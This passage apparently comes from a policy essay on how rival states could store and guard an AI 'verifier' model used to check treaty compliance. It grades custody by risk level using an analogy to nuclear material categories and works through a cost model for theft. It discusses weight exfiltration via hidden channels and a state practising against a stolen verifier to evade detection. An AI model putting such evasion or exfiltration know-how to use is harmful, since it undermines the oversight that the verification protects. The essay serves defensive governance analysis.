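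The host country could still seize the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every data-storing device there without the other's consent. This right is especially useful for a verifier model because B has the original weights at home and A has the original records, so wiping the site only interrupts an inspection. B can therefore set the alarm to go off at the slightest sign of trouble. A might wipe the machines to avoid a bad verdict, but B would still have the hashes and could demand the same records again.

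According to the paper, some of the site's security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and letting both sides inspect everything makes them harder to solve. Disconnecting the site from all networks would stop remote theft but make it hard for the two states to monitor the site from outside. The paper also argues that hosting the site gives a country little extra power, apart from the risk to the information inside. That risk is serious if the site holds one of the best models in the world, though it may be minor if the site holds only a set of test questions.

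IFP, an American policy institute, recommended in 2026 that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre. It separately called for guidelines on protecting weights from theft, with a prototype in a government facility. A joint site for a valuable verifier would need to be both fully verifiable and secure against theft. Two separate prototypes, even if they work well, might not show that one building can be both, because foreign inspectors who can check everything in it also learn how its defences work.

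### How nuclear guards grade what they protect

A joint site is too expensive for a model that nobody would want to steal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, handles a similar problem by recommending stronger protection for material that would be more useful in a bomb. *Appendix M to Part 110*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduces the IAEA's categories, of which Category I calls for the strongest protection. These are the thresholds for fresh material, with uranium measured by its uranium-235 content.

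| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10–20% | – | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

Six kilograms of uranium-235 belong in Category I if the uranium is highly enriched, in Category III at 15% enrichment, and in no category at 4%, because a thief with the less enriched material would still have to enrich it further. B's recovery-cost test similarly measures how much work a thief would still have to do after stealing a model.

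The comparison with nuclear material fails in two ways. First, a state can put a site in a lower category by keeping less plutonium there, but every copy of a model is complete. If B places ten copies in A's data centres, A has ten chances to steal the same model. Second, plutonium stays useful to a bomb-maker for thousands of years, so the rules can change slowly. The IAEA published this guidance in 1975 and revised it five times between 1977 and 2010, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025). But in less than a year, a model can go from secret frontier technology to something anyone can download, so B would have to reclassify its verifier much more often.

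### Four levels of verifier

Nobody has published a scale like the IAEA's for verifier models. The four levels below synthesize the evidence on theft, narrow models and security, and no government or standards body has endorsed them. A "neutral custodian" is a third party that keeps the weights. "Split keys" means that several parties each hold part of the key that decrypts the weights.

| Level | A copy in each state | Neutral custodian | Split keys | Joint site |
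|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No better than public models | Yes | Hardly needed | Not needed | Only to protect evidence |
| 2. Narrow, with little recoverable ability | Yes, in sealed enclosures | Possible, but slower | Cheap extra protection | Rarely worth the cost |
| 3. Months ahead of public models | No | Only with guards from both sides | Needed for transport and storage | Yes, for one audit at a time |
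| 4. At or beyond the frontier | No | No | Not enough | Perhaps not |

B should classify the model by its value to whichever plausible thief would gain most from it. A model only slightly better than A's best could still be far ahead of anything the host of a neutral site has. B should also classify the whole package, including any adapter or secret instructions, so a public model with an adapter trained on intelligence reports doesn't belong at level 1.

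**At level 1**, each state can keep a copy of the model and run it wherever the evidence is. Anyone can download the weights, so B doesn't need a custodian to guard them, and splitting the key would achieve nothing. The two states may still want a third party to keep the official hash and settle disputes over which version they agreed to use. A joint site might help if A wanted to keep its records off B's equipment in B's own country, but B has no reason to pay for one to protect the model.

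**Level 2.** A narrow verifier can go to A's data centres in an enclosure that both sides have inspected and sealed. *Verification for International AI Governance* has a speculative design for A's own military computers, which B could adapt to hold its verifier. Both sides inspect a shipping container of computers before A moves it to a secret location. Sensors report any tampering, and a container that loses contact for too long has to come back for another inspection. Replacing a faulty chip means opening the container and inspecting it all again, but a small model needs few chips, so B could include spares.

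The main danger at level 2 is that A will practise against a stolen copy. If all ten data centres have the same verifier, A needs to steal only one to prepare for inspections at the other nine. B could train a different version for each site, which would help if the versions don't share blind spots. It could also hold back part of the decryption key until an inspection begins, so that A can't run the model or copy it in readable form in the months between inspections. A neutral custodian could store the copies and bring one to each inspection, but that would delay surprise visits for little gain.

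A **Level 3** model, which is months ahead of public ones, shouldn't be kept in A's territory, where A could seize it. It should go to one or a few joint sites, in countries where neither rival controls the police, and stay there only during an audit. Afterwards, turning off the power normally erases the model from the AI chips' memory, and both sides can watch staff destroy the drives that carried it.

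Short visits limit how much a slow leak can carry out. Over a five-day audit, a hidden channel of one kilobit per second could carry 54 megabytes, or about 0.005% of a one-terabyte model. Short visits help less against a planned raid, because the thief can wait until the model is there. Each visit also requires another delivery, which someone might intercept or record. Leaving an encrypted copy at the site would avoid those deliveries but give a raider something to take. If B can guard the journey, it should prefer to bring the weights each time.

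A custodian can be neutral between A and B and still want the model, especially if its country has no frontier AI. Both rivals would therefore need guards at the site. A host with few advanced chips would have trouble using the weights at scale, but it could sell them. B should choose a host that depends on good relations with both rivals and ideally has little to gain from the model.

Split keys help protect the weights during delivery and storage, but not during the audit, when the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. If all the holders must agree to unlock the model, each of them also has a veto. *Verification for International AI Governance* raises this problem for a different use of split keys, licences that allow chips to run. Here, A could refuse its part of the key whenever it expected a bad verdict. The states could let any two of three holders unlock the model, but then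 A and the custodian could unlock it without B, so B should insist that its own part is always required.

**Level 4.** A frontier model may have no acceptable holder outside the place that already has it. The protection it needs doesn't exist yet, and neither a neutral custodian nor a split key would provide it. A joint site might be good enough one day, but B would first have to show that with models whose loss it could accept.

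The remaining option is for A to send the evidence to B's territory. A might agree to this for a few hundred harmless-looking records if B sent as many in return, but it is unlikely to agree for military work. If neither side will compromise, the states should rewrite the rule so that a weaker verifier can check it. For example, inspectors can check a limit on the number of chips by counting them, without using a model.

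### A worked comparison

B can compare these choices by putting rough numbers on them. In the example below, all the units are invented. Undetected cheating by A would cost B 100 units, and detecting it in time would avoid the whole loss. The value of a verifier to B is then

100 × d − q × T − R

where d is the chance of detecting the cheating, q the chance that someone steals the weights, T the loss from a theft and R the cost of running a joint site. National copies have a theft probability of 0.5 and no extra running cost. A joint site reduces the probability to 0.1 and costs 5 to run.

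| Verifier | d | T | Value with national copies | Value at a joint site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 2 | 39 | 34.8 |
| Public-level | 0.7 | 5 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| Frontier | 0.9 | 120 | 30 | 73 |

For the frontier model with national copies, the sum is 90 − 0.5 × 120, or 30. Moving the model to a joint site reduces the expected loss from theft from 60 to 12, which easily justifies the running cost. For the other two models, theft would cost B so little that a joint site would cost more than it saves. T is small but not zero even for the public-level model, because a thief might also take B's instructions or other secrets.

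The custody arrangement therefore changes which model B should choose. With national copies, the frontier model is the worst of the three, although it detects the most cheating. At the joint site it is the best, with a value of 73, compared with 67.5 for the public-level model in its own best arrangement. That holds only while

90 − 120 × q − 5 > 67.5

which means that q must stay below about 0.15. B would need to know that the chance of theft is 10% and not 15%, and no security expert can estimate it that precisely. If 10% is the chance for a single year, the chance over five years is 41%, far above the limit.

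Small changes to the other assumptions can reverse the result too.

| Change | Public-level, national copies | Frontier, joint site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 73 |
| A freeze doubles the loss from a stolen frontier model | 67.5 | 61 |
| If A steals the frontier model, practice reduces detection to 0.4 | 67.5 | 68 |
| Better explanations from A raise the public model's detection to 0.8 | 77.5 | 73 |
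| There is only an even chance that A would cheat | 32.5 | 28 |

The last row matters most because the original example assumes that A will cheat. B gains from detection only if A cheats, but it can lose the weights to A's host country or a criminal group even if A is honest. With these figures, B should choose the frontier model only if it thinks A is more than 72.5% likely to cheat. States that are so suspicious of each other rarely sign treaties. However, a strong verifier may also deter A from cheating, a benefit the formula leaves out.

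The theft probabilities are also too simple. A thief will try harder to steal a frontier model than a weak one, so q can't be 0.1 for both at the same site. B should estimate q separately for each model, based on the most capable attackers who would want it.

The formula counts only B's losses, but others would bear losses too. A has to send its records to the joint site, and any leak there hurts A. If A values that risk at 10 units, it will prefer the public-level model in its own building, whatever B's sum comes to. The company that made the frontier model would lose much of its business if the weights leaked, while the government would get the benefit of catching A, so the company may ask for compensation before it lends the model. If criminals got the weights, many of their victims would live in countries that had no part in the decision. B would have to add those losses to T if it wanted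 the sum to reflect more than its own interests.

### Re-testing and upgrades

A model's level can fall or rise without any change to the model. A verifier six months ahead of public models in January may be at level 1 by July, and B can then move it out of the joint site and let each state hold a copy. The level may rise if a new fine-tuning method restores abilities to a narrow model that seemed safe, or if a freeze turns a lead of months into a lead of years. B should repeat the recovery-cost test when a much better open-weight model comes out or researchers publish a stronger attack, and before the treaty tightens its limits.

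Frequent upgrades keep the gain from theft high. Suppose each new verifier is six months ahead of public models when B installs it, and public progress continues at its usual pace. If B replaces the verifier once a year, the lead falls to nothing after six months and averages 1.5 months over the year. If B replaces it every three months, the lead never falls below three months and averages 4.5. B would make four deliveries a year instead of one, and a thief who succeeded at a random time would gain three times the lead on average. B should upgrade when its tests show that the old verifier misses too much, not just because a newer model exists. At level 1, B can upgrade as often as it likes.

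A strict treaty might prevent upgrades. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. B would need an exception to train a new verifier on that scale, but an exception for verifiers would let both rivals keep developing stronger AI in the name of inspection, and the resulting models would be among the most valuable things in the world to steal. It would be safer to put a verifier under the same limits as every other model and keep it effective with better tools, questions and human review.

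### Retiring old versions

A verifier that is too outdated to use may still help someone cheat, because its successor probably shares some of its blind spots, especially if B made one by fine-tuning the other. The old verifier may also contain secrets that are still current. B should therefore remove old versions from every enclosure and have both sides watch the destruction of any hardware that could have stored them. It should keep one copy at home in case A disputes an old result and B needs to repeat the inspection. Level 1 models don't need these precautions.

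Witnesses can confirm that a drive was destroyed, but not that nobody copied it first. So B should assume that an old version may have leaked, and avoid reusing its secret questions or training examples in the next one.

### After a theft

The NRC has published a version of the IAEA's guidance with a section on finding and recovering stolen nuclear material. B can't recover stolen weights, so it can only reduce their value to the thief and find out what damage they have already done.

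If A might be the thief, B has to stop relying at once on the stolen verifier and any other verifier that shares its instructions. B should then use a different model to re-examine A's records since the earliest date the theft could have happened, because A may have practised against the old verifier for months before B noticed.

For a more general model, B should also prepare for the thief to use it. B still has its own copy, so it can use the model to find weaknesses in its networks and repair them before the thief exploits them. It can ask for extra checks on large groups of chips, since a thief needs many chips to run a frontier model at scale. If the secrets in the weights could identify a spy or an informant, B needs to warn that person immediately.

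If a model is stolen, B could publish it so that the thief no longer has an advantage over everyone else. This would be reckless for a frontier model, but it may be sensible for a narrow verifier that A has already learned to fool, because researchers could then help B find its faults.

If the verifier is stolen, B may never learn who took it. At a joint site, the suspects include A, the host country, B's own staff and any outsider who got in. Before they install the model, the two states should agree on who would investigate a theft, which rooms and computers the investigators could examine, and what they would use as a verifier in the meantime. A public model would be good enough as a temporary replacement, even if it detected less. The treaty shouldn't end automatically after a theft, because a third state that opposed it could then end it by stealing the verifier.
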